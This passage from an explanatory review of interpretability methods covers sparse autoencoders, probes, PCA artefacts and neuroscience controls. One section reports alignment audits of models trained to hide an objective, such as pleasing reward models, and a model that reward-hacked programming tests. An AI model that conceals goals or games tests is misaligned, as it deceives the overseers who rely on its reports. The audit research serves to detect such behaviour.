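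This information can be used to select events with lower error. The median angular error over all events was 51.3 degrees. Keeping the 20% of events for which a linear model predicted the lowest error reduced the median to 3.2 degrees, while keeping the brightest 20% reduced it only to 20.2 degrees. Latent 640 could not rank events this way because it was active on just 14% of them.

Probes also recovered the shape of the light pattern, which no single latent captured. One measure of shape was how closely the pulses follow a line. A probe on the activations explained 52% of the variance in this measure, and a probe on all 1,024 latents explained 53%. The best single latent explained 12%, and 128 selected latents were needed to reach 90% of the full set's performance. The SAE had kept the information but spread it over many latents, so a researcher who inspected them one by one would have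 missed it.

The choice of layer mattered too. In the final layer, no latent identified an event's depth in the detector well (the best AUC was 0.598), but an SAE trained on the second layer had a depth latent with an AUC of 0.986.

The SAE represented clean and auxiliary activity separately, whereas PCA merged them. It also found candidates that the researchers had not specified in advance. The activation of 207 latents rose or fell steadily with the vertical angle of the neutrino's path, and 61 varied with horizontal direction. None of these latents passed the matched tests, and the horizontal pattern probably reflects an uneven distribution of events in the sample.

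In a further analysis, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated how the direction head responds to small changes in its input and found an axis that accounted for 98% of the head's total sensitivity. This axis matched none of the validated latents or labelled properties. It also describes most individual events poorly, because a minority of highly sensitive events dominates the total. The researchers showed that moving activity along such axes changes the predicted direction, but they could not say what the main axis represents.

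### A hidden objective

In an audit, researchers can plant a property in a network and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue the objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

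SAEs were among several techniques used in the audit, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. The investigator asks the model to write the user's next message, hoping the model has learned to hide the objective only when it writes as the assistant.

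We cannot tell from three successes in four attempts how much the SAE contributed, because teams differ in skill and people who know the answer cannot play again. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, AI agents instead play the same game many times. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

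### Comparisons with simpler tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such results hold more widely. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second language model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

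An SAE did help in one case. The investigator detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But the plain-text tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so the SAE revealed nothing that a simpler method would miss.

Even when a latent has a good name, someone still has to turn that name into the right hypothesis. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the given tests. The SAE revealed a closely related latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

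Studies of models with secrets have compared SAEs with the logit lens, which passes activations from a middle layer through the model's final output step to see which words they make most likely. The logit lens needs neither labels nor a trained dictionary. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), one SAE latent was strongly active for the secret word "smile", although the model never wrote it. The logit lens often revealed such words too. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found that both tools helped an AI auditor, but the best methods that used only the model's text helped more. Lists of words were more useful than written descriptions of latents, partly because the descriptions varied in quality.

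*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding how two language models differ, a task closer to the headline example. One method had a language model list the differences between pairs of responses, then grouped and summarised them. The other passed the responses through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often for one model's responses. The hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate on new responses.

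The two methods differed mainly in how they described what they found. When a new version of Google's Gemini used more tables, the first method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE method described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. Only the first method detected that another model's average response length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method found a planted assumption that the user was female, which seldom affected responses to the study's prompts.

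This result is less favourable to SAEs than the headline comparison that Peng and colleagues cite. The tasks differ, but the baseline may also contribute to the gap. Kempf and colleagues had their language model examine every pair of responses before proposing any general difference, which is more thorough than asking it for hypotheses directly.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues used several training methods to give models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. How easily interpretability tools revealed a quirk still depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into a model's original training data instead of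 adding them afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked a stronger language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to SAE latents and their descriptions did not improve its predictions. Across the settings tested on Gemma, the AUC changed by between −0.005 and +0.004.

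Karvonen and colleagues suggest that earlier audits looked more promising because they used planted quirks, which can activate a concept unrelated to the prompt and so stand out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the parameter names, and is harder to pick out because many other parts of the prompt activate latents too. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one led to the other.

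This experiment tests whether SAEs help judge a hypothesis, but their supporters mainly recommend them for suggesting one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore examined four published cases in which a related tool, which describes activations in sentences, had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour to two older language models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

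The researchers wrote these descriptions knowing the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Someone had also already noticed each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that interpretability tools could still be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for behaviour nobody has noticed. Their experiments did not test this use.

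## Synthetic data in which the true features are known

When an SAE and a probe disagree about a property of a language model, researchers often cannot tell which is right. They can avoid this problem by generating the activations themselves, much as Pospelov and colleagues generated artificial calcium signals. They choose a set of directions, decide which are active on each example and how strongly, and add up the active directions, each scaled by its strength. They then train an SAE on the sums alone and compare its latents with the true features. They check both the direction of each latent and the examples on which it is active, because a latent can point in the right direction and still be active on the wrong examples.

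### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because earlier synthetic tests were small, often with fewer than ten independent features. Their data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a sum

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a constant. About 34 features are active on an average example. With 21 times as many directions as dimensions, the absolute cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

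The generator draws one random number per feature and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds set how often features occur, from 40% of examples for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest, following a power law, as word frequencies in a text do. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.

The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees of parent and child features. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time.

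Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million examples: standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. The standard SAE has an L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of examples, and JumpReLU removes activations below a learned threshold. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts the contribution of each before choosing the next.

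The researchers measured how much variance each SAE explained and how closely its decoder directions matched the true ones. They also treated each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matched best. Precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

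Accuracy would be misleading here. For a feature that occurs once in 1,000 examples, a detector that never fires is 99.9% accurate, but its recall is zero.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, and matched the true directions best, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the features badly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained even more variance, but its directions matched the true ones less well and its F1 fell, because it used overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would therefore have selected one of the worst at identifying features.

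### Why the probes scored higher

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. A linear classifier can therefore read these features almost perfectly from the activations, so the SAEs' lower scores are not due to missing information. The researchers attribute the gap to the SAEs' design and training, since the features are linear directions in these data.

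However, the probes had an easier task. The researchers trained them on about 1.6 million activations labelled with their active features, so the probes did not have to discover which features exist. The researchers also chose each probe's threshold to maximize F1 on validation data, whereas they counted a latent as active whenever its activation was above zero. A higher threshold would help a latent that responds weakly to overlapping features, but the published comparison does not show how much of the gap this would close.

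In another respect, the scoring favours the SAEs. The score is the average F1 over latents, with each latent compared to its best-matching feature, so a feature that no latent matches does not lower it. An SAE with 4,096 latents can therefore score 0.88 even though at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features, or three quarters, have no latent of their own. Several latents can also match the same feature, so the benchmark separately measures how many different features the latents cover.

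An SAE with too few latents is also more likely to mix features, because one latent combining two features that often occur together can reduce the reconstruction error more than a latent for either one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs narrow on purpose, since a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

Having enough latents does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

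### New combinations of familiar features

The SynthSAEBench probes were tested on the same kinds of feature combinations that occurred in their training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested combinations that never occurred in training. Each activation was a sum of a few features with strengths between 0 and 1, in a space with fewer dimensions than features. The task was to decide whether the strength of feature 1 exceeded 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in testing only with features from the second half. The features in the second half also appeared in training, but without feature 1.

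A small example shows why a linear readout fails on this task. Let three features have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, as in the earlier example of superposition:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in testing. The features have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the activation is (y₁, y₂). The readout y₁ + 0.58y₂ gives the following values.

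| Active features | Readout | True strength of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −z₃ | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (testing) | z₁ − z₃ | z₁ |

The rule "the readout is above 0.5" is always correct in training. On the new pair, feature 3 lowers the readout. If z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the activation is (0.6, −0.52) and the readout is 0.3, so the rule wrongly classifies feature 1 as weak. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule is correct on 62.5% of new examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for this accuracy when the first direction is twice as long as the others. At these angles, that accuracy is 75%.

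Training on all three pairs would not make an exact linear readout possible. The weights would have to give 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂ and d₃, and therefore 1 for the sum of all three. But the three directions add up to (0, 0), for which any weights give 0.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish linear representation, where the activity is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover the features. In a space of d dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, the interference from k active features adds up to about k/√d, so the width that a linear readout needs grows roughly with k². They prove that even the best choice of directions and readouts cannot do much better.

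Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. If the unknown constants in the formulas equal one, a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, while a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about 920. For SynthSAEBench, the same formulas give roughly 2,000 and 210, and its 768 dimensions lie in between. Its linear probes could still do well because the limit applies to the worst combination of features, whereas their F1 is averaged over ordinary examples.

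### Why a trained encoder fails too

An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, but each latent is only a linear readout followed by a ReLU. In the three-feature example, the correct strength of feature 1 is

z₁ = ReLU(y₁ + 0.58|y₂|)

The weight on y₂ must be 0.58 when y₂ is positive and −0.58 when it is negative, but a latent has only one weight on y₂. Training on the familiar pairs can produce ReLU(y₁ + 0.58y₂), which is correct for both pairs. On the new example, this latent gives 0.3 instead of 0.9, as the linear probe does.

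A larger encoder can represent the missing bend, but the training data don't determine which bend is right. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in a similar three-feature experiment, the encoder recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly. It was still completely wrong on the new pair, because it encoded those examples as combinations from training.

### Solving the problem separately for each input

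Per-input sparse coding does not use a trained encoder. For each activation y, it searches for the strengths z that minimise

½‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the feature directions, together called the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with all strengths at zero. In each round it adjusts all of them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them towards zero. It usually needs at least 100 rounds.

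In the three-feature example, many sets of strengths reproduce the activation (0.6, −0.52). Because the directions add up to zero, increasing all three strengths by the same amount t changes nothing:

(0.9 + t, t, 0.6 + t)

If strengths cannot be negative, their sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct strengths, (0.9, 0, 0.6). With a small λ, the search finds strengths close to these even if features 1 and 3 have never occurred together.

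If negative strengths were allowed, the sparsity criterion would select the wrong features. Setting t = −0.6 would give (0.3, −0.6, 0), which reproduces the activation equally well and has an L1 norm of 0.9 instead of 1.5.

Matching pursuit also works on each input separately, but it never revises a strength it has assigned. Suppose two features have strengths of 1 and 0.8, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. Matching pursuit assigns 1.4 to the first feature, because part of the second lies along the same direction. It then assigns only 0.6 to the second. FISTA can correct such errors because it keeps adjusting all the strengths together.

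### The dictionary is the harder part

Using FISTA with the true directions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues answered the question about feature 1 correctly on about 97% of new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the activations contain the necessary information. But researchers don't know the true directions in a real network, so this result is an upper limit on what per-input coding can achieve.

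FISTA was much less successful with directions learned by SAEs. For most types of SAE, replacing the encoder with FISTA hardly helped, and the recovered strengths still correlated at only about 0.15–0.4 with the true ones. FISTA did work well with the directions from the TopK SAE with 100 features, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions.

A classical alternative learns the dictionary by alternately using FISTA to find the strengths for the current directions and changing the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, this method reached 88% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 68% for a linear probe. It needed about 1,000 training examples, while SAEs still trailed the probe when trained on 100,000.

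The alternating method did not scale well. With 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The TopK SAE also failed at this size. It activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them matched features that were present. A linear probe does not have to learn a whole dictionary, which helps explain why it can do better on a single labelled question even when it cannot recover all the features.

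### When sparse data determine the features

Even a perfect search can find the true dictionary only if the data rule out all others. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this happens under three conditions:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, without noise.
- No two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation.
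- Every possible set of k features occurs often enough, with sufficiently varied strengths.

Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with at most k active features per example must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a dictionary.

The three-feature example meets the second condition only when one feature is active at a time. With two features active, the strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6) and (0.3, −0.6, 0) produce the same activation. The ban on negative strengths resolves this ambiguity, but the theorem does not assume that strengths are non-negative.

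Drawing k + 1 random examples from every possible set of k features is enough to meet the third condition. That takes nine examples for three features taken two at a time, and about 190 trillion for 100 features taken ten at a time. This many are not necessary, since the alternating method recovered 100 features well from about 1,000 examples.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study conditions closer to practice, which allow some reconstruction error and do not require every combination of features. Features that occur together must still point in sufficiently different directions, and the combinations must be varied enough. The guarantee is also weaker. Two training runs will find nearly the same directions and activations, but these may not be the true features.

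Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Two training runs could therefore find the same feature directions but differ in which features they mark as present in a sentence.

### Which conditions realistic data break

Variety is the condition that real data most clearly have trouble meeting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in the extreme case where two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If they also always have the same strength, the data contain only the sum of their directions. Labels would not help, just as regression could not separate stimulus from choice in an animal that never made an error.

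Hierarchies cause a milder version of this problem. The variety condition of Nelson and colleagues requires that every feature is sometimes the only one two examples share. "Golden retriever" cannot meet this condition if "dog" is a separate feature, because any two examples that share "golden retriever" also share "dog". No child feature in SynthSAEBench can meet it either, for the same reason. Hierarchies also violate the third condition of Hillar and Sommer, because a child never occurs without its parent, and this is exactly the situation in which feature absorption arises.

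The other conditions are also doubtful for language models. SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained, and nobody knows how many features the model has or how many are active at once. Researchers don't know the true directions, so they cannot check whether these are sufficiently different, but they can check the directions an SAE has learned. Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, a case the classical theory does not cover.

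Some theoretical work avoids these difficulties by assuming simpler data. For example, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses features that are independent and equally frequent, whereas words and concepts in real text depend on one another and differ in frequency.

The guarantee doesn't hold for data that violate a condition, but an SAE may still recover many of the features. The F1 of 0.88 in SynthSAEBench, for example, was measured on data with many hierarchies.

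### How the generating assumptions favour one method

All these experiments build activations by adding fixed directions, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, reasoning that an SAE that fails when its main assumption holds is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but the scores may not carry over to real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the extent of the hierarchy.

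Such choices may reverse the ranking of SAE types. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on SynthSAEBench, where two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, the structure these SAEs were designed to handle. Korznikov and colleagues used features with no hierarchy or correlations. When these features were also equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions and Matryoshka SAEs only 0.03%. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of latents and the measure of recovery, so hierarchy may not explain the whole reversal.

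The data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues suit per-input coding. They contain no noise, the number of active features never exceeds a fixed limit, and the directions are random, so different sparse combinations probably produce different activations. The test also penalises classifiers that rely on which features occurred together in training. SynthSAEBench favours probes, because it supplies correct labels for every feature and tests the probes on kinds of combination like those in training.

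Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, using eight text-classification tasks. Classifiers based on per-input coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for probes on the raw activations and 94.6% for TopK SAEs. The lead over probes was only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 20 in the synthetic test with 100 features. But these tasks did not involve new combinations, where per-input coding should help most. No public benchmark yet withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody knows how much of the 20-point lead would remain.

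## Structure reported where none exists

Researchers can use synthetic data with known features to measure how much of that structure a method recovers. They can also remove the structure and see what the method still finds. They have done this with neurons unrelated to the task, signals without oscillations, randomly assigned labels, and untrained networks.

### Drifting neurons that seem to encode value

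An animal that repeatedly chooses between two actions may keep an estimate of how much reward each one brings, called its action value. In the standard model, the value Q of the chosen action moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward R, which is 1 or 0:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

With α = 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55, so values change gradually over tens of trials. Several studies recorded neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, and regressed each neuron's spike counts on the values of both actions. They called a neuron an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients was significant, and typically found that 10–40% of neurons qualified.

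Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this analysis to simulated neurons with no connection to the task. Each neuron started at 2.5 spikes per second, and its rate changed by a small random amount after every trial. They paired these neurons with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The analysis classified 42% of the unrelated neurons as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced just under 10%. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode a value, so the proportion of significant neurons could not distinguish the two populations.

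As with the artificial calcium signals of Pospelov and colleagues, the significance test wrongly treats successive samples, here trials, as independent. If a neuron's rate and an action's value both happen to be high on one trial, both will probably still be high on the next. The test treats the repeated match as new evidence. Suppose that neighbouring trials have a correlation of 0.9 in both signals, and that this correlation fades geometrically with distance. The variance of a chance correlation between the signals is then larger by a factor of

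(1 + 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 9.5

so 400 trials contain about as much evidence as 42 independent ones. About half of all unrelated neurons would pass a test that should admit 5%.

Longer experiments don't solve the problem of false positives. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall. For neurons whose activity follows a random walk, the share should in theory rise with the number of trials, because smaller and smaller coefficients count as significant.

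Real neurons drift enough for this to matter. The same analysis classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as "action-value" neurons, although neither experiment involved the simulated values. Two earlier studies had tried to correct for this problem, one by shuffling spike counts within blocks and the other by adding earlier spike counts to the regression. Both corrections left too many false positives because neither removed all of the slow correlation.

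Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each neuron with action values from other sessions, which drift just as slowly but which the neuron cannot have encoded. A neuron passes only if its coefficient for its own session is extreme compared with its coefficients for the others. This test brought the share of random-walk neurons that passed back down to about 10%, while still identifying 29% of the true value neurons. In recordings from rat basal ganglia, a group of regions that includes the striatum, the standard analysis had classified 32% of neurons as encoding action values. With the new test, 3.6% passed, at a stricter threshold that about 2% would pass by chance.

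That drop does not show that the striatum lacks value signals, because the stricter test also misses many real ones. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) answers the criticism by arguing that slow correlations cannot account for all the value signals reported in several brain areas.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several tests on simulated drifting signals. One of the best, the pseudosession method, can be used when the experimenter generates a variable at random, such as the order of blocks. The experimenter generates many new sequences by the same rule and checks whether the neuron's activity tracks the real sequence more closely than the new ones. Action values also depend on the animal's choices, so new block sequences alone are not enough to test whether a neuron's activity tracks them.

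A different experimental design can avoid the problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated one in which a coloured cue on each trial indicated one of four pairs of reward probabilities, in random order. Regressing late spike counts on these probabilities classified 59% of true value neurons, but only 8.5% of random-walk neurons, as value neurons. Regressing on the estimated values from the same experiment would have reintroduced the problem, because those estimates still change slowly.

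Slow drift in neural activity can produce a TDR axis for a slowly changing variable that the neurons don't encode. TDR uses every neuron's coefficient, significant or not, so it would return an axis even if all the neurons merely drifted. Splitting the trials randomly into halves wouldn't reveal the error, since both halves would contain the same drift. Mante and colleagues varied motion and colour strength randomly from trial to trial, which protects the axes for those two variables from this error.

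Comparing sessions cannot correct the error of labeling a neuron with one variable when it encodes a related one. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated neurons that encoded the probability of choosing one action, in a model whose learning rule never computed action values. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. Choice probability is correlated with both action values, but noise often leaves only one regression coefficient significant, and the analysis wrongly treats the other as zero.

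### Waves from smooth signals

PCA can turn slow, irregular signals into regular waves, an effect Shinn described in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording explain in a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that the effect appears when signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of one another.

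The reason lies in how activity at different times covaries across neurons. The covariances for all pairs of times form a matrix, and its eigenvectors are the time courses of the principal components. If the signals are smooth and behave similarly throughout the recording, the covariance between two times depends only on the number of steps k between them, so it can be written c(k).

Now suppose that the end of the recording joins its beginning. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave of frequency ω gives

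Σ c(k) cos(ω(t − k)) = cos(ωt) × Σ c(k) cos(ωk)

because the remaining terms, which contain sin(ωk), cancel between positive and negative gaps. The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, which is the definition of an eigenvector. The constant is the variance of that component. In smooth signals, neighbouring moments are similar, so slow waves have the largest constants and become the leading components.

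Four time points are enough to check this. Let the covariance be 1 at the same moment, 0.5 between neighbours and 0 between opposite points:

| Time course | Shape | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | constant | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | one cycle, cosine | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | one cycle, sine | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | two cycles | 0 |

Plotting the cosine component against the sine component gives a closed loop, which a researcher could mistake for rotating population activity, even though nothing in this covariance favours an oscillation. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* uses the same argument to explain why PCA plots so often show loops. In real recordings the end does not join the beginning, so the components are only approximately sinusoidal.

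To demonstrate the effect of shifts, Konstantin (2012) applied PCA to 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a sequence of 50 random levels, each lasting five steps. This gave sine and cosine waves, although the original sequence contained neither.

Small differences in timing can also create extra components without any periodic signal. Kobak and colleagues consider a population in which every neuron i carries the same signal z(t) with its own weight aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is approximately

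aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. The first term gives a component shaped like the signal, and the second gives one shaped like its derivative. If the signal is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and the shifts have a standard deviation of 50, the second component has about 3% of the first one's variance. A researcher cannot dismiss it for being small, because the preparatory factors in the pedalling task were small too.

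This pattern can appear even when a method uses task labels. Kobak and colleagues found it in their own demixed PCA of the vibration task, where the second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. They think these components are likely artifacts of combining neurons from different sessions, since the timing of an animal's responses varies between sessions.

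The prefrontal recordings also came mostly from separate sessions, so timing differences could have contributed to the extra dimensions that Aoi and colleagues found for each variable. If the neurons themselves respond at different delays, the population pattern really changes over time. But if the delays differ because the animal was faster on some days, the rotation is partly an artifact of combining sessions. Their comparison with random data does not distinguish these two sources of delay.

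A longer dispute concerns jPCA, a method that looks for rotations within the leading principal components. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes how researchers repeatedly had to revise the control. The first control shuffled neurons' responses between conditions. Michaels and colleagues then found that jPCA also produced rotations in a model whose neurons simply represented aspects of movement. The original shuffle could not distinguish this case from rotational dynamics, so they proposed one that preserved the covariance between neurons. A more elaborate control later supported the view that the structure in the recordings was more than a by-product of simpler features. Lebedev and colleagues still argued that the rotations could reflect activity travelling across the population as a wave.

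PCA uses only means and covariances, so data sets that share them have the same components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single cloud of points, several separate clouds and a drawing of a dinosaur. To test whether a wave found by PCA is real, researchers can therefore apply the same PCA to random signals that are as smooth as the recordings. They can also analyse only half the recording. The period of an artefactual wave will usually shorten to fit the new window, whereas a real oscillation will keep its period.

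Methods that use other criteria need controls for the errors they are prone to make. Sparse component analysis, for example, would be more likely to divide smooth activity into successive stages, and the delay-period control tested for this.

### Probes trained on random labels

Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not always reveal memorisation. The activations at a word usually contain enough information to identify the word, and common words occur in both training and test sentences. A part-of-speech probe could therefore learn word by word that "house" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the network does not represent nouns and verbs as categories.

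Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve in this way. A control task gives each word a fixed random label, so "house" might have label 7 in every sentence. The labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning which label goes with which word. If each occurrence of a word got a new random label instead, no probe could do better than chance on held-out sentences, and the test would not measure memorisation.

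Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the control labels. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 94% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the network, because memorisation alone explains much less of its score. The first probe could have scored almost as well even if the network didn't represent parts of speech, so its result leaves open whether the network does.

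Random labels also have no consistent relation to other properties. A control task therefore cannot detect a probe that relies on a correlated property, such as the one that predicted an animal's choice from activity that encoded only colour.

### Probes on networks with random weights

Whereas a control task changes the labels and keeps the same network, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, keep the labels and replace the network with an untrained one. They argue that high probe accuracy is too weak a test of a linear representation, because a linear readout can be accurate even with random features if there are enough of them.

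Each unit of a random network computes some arbitrary curved function of the input. With many different curves to choose from, a linear probe can combine them into a good approximation of almost any smooth property. For a class of random features, Kutluozen and colleagues show that the number of units required is at most

d = kK²R² / (εδ)

where k is the number of properties, ε the permitted squared error and δ the permitted probability of failure. K limits the size of each unit's output, and R measures how difficult the properties are to build from these functions. Halving the permitted error doubles this number of units.

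An accurate probe is thus compatible with two very different networks. In one, which they call a linear world model, the chosen properties account for most of the variation in activity. In the other, the properties are present but make up a small part of a rich mixture. Three measurements can help to tell them apart:

- Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that a linear regression on the properties explains.
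- Spectral concentration measures how much of the variation along the leading principal components is a linear function of the properties, after each component has been scaled to equal variance.
- Transfer measures whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

Reverse predictivity comes from the same kind of regression as TDR. Suppose 100 units have equal variance, two of them encode one property each, and the other 98 carry unrelated signals. A probe can recover both properties with an R² of 1, but the properties explain only 2% of the variance. Two properties can explain at most as much variance as the first two principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report reverse predictivity as a fraction of that limit.

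They first tested these measurements in a simulation with two properties. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions converted the properties into inputs to a small network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the properties, with or without a penalty on large weights. For the last column below, the probes were trained on points near the centre of the range and tested on points further out.

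| Network with 1,024 units | Probe R² | Reverse predictivity | Probe R² outside training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight penalty | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Trained, without penalty | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

Decoding from the random network was already nearly perfect at about 100 units. Probe accuracy could not distinguish it from either trained network, but reverse predictivity distinguished all three. The penalty made a difference because reading out a weak signal requires large weights, so the penalty favors making the chosen signals strong.

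The researchers then drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and western. Every scene contained four people and two animals, each with a horizontal position and a depth, for a total of 12 properties. They recorded the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and compared the model with an untrained copy.

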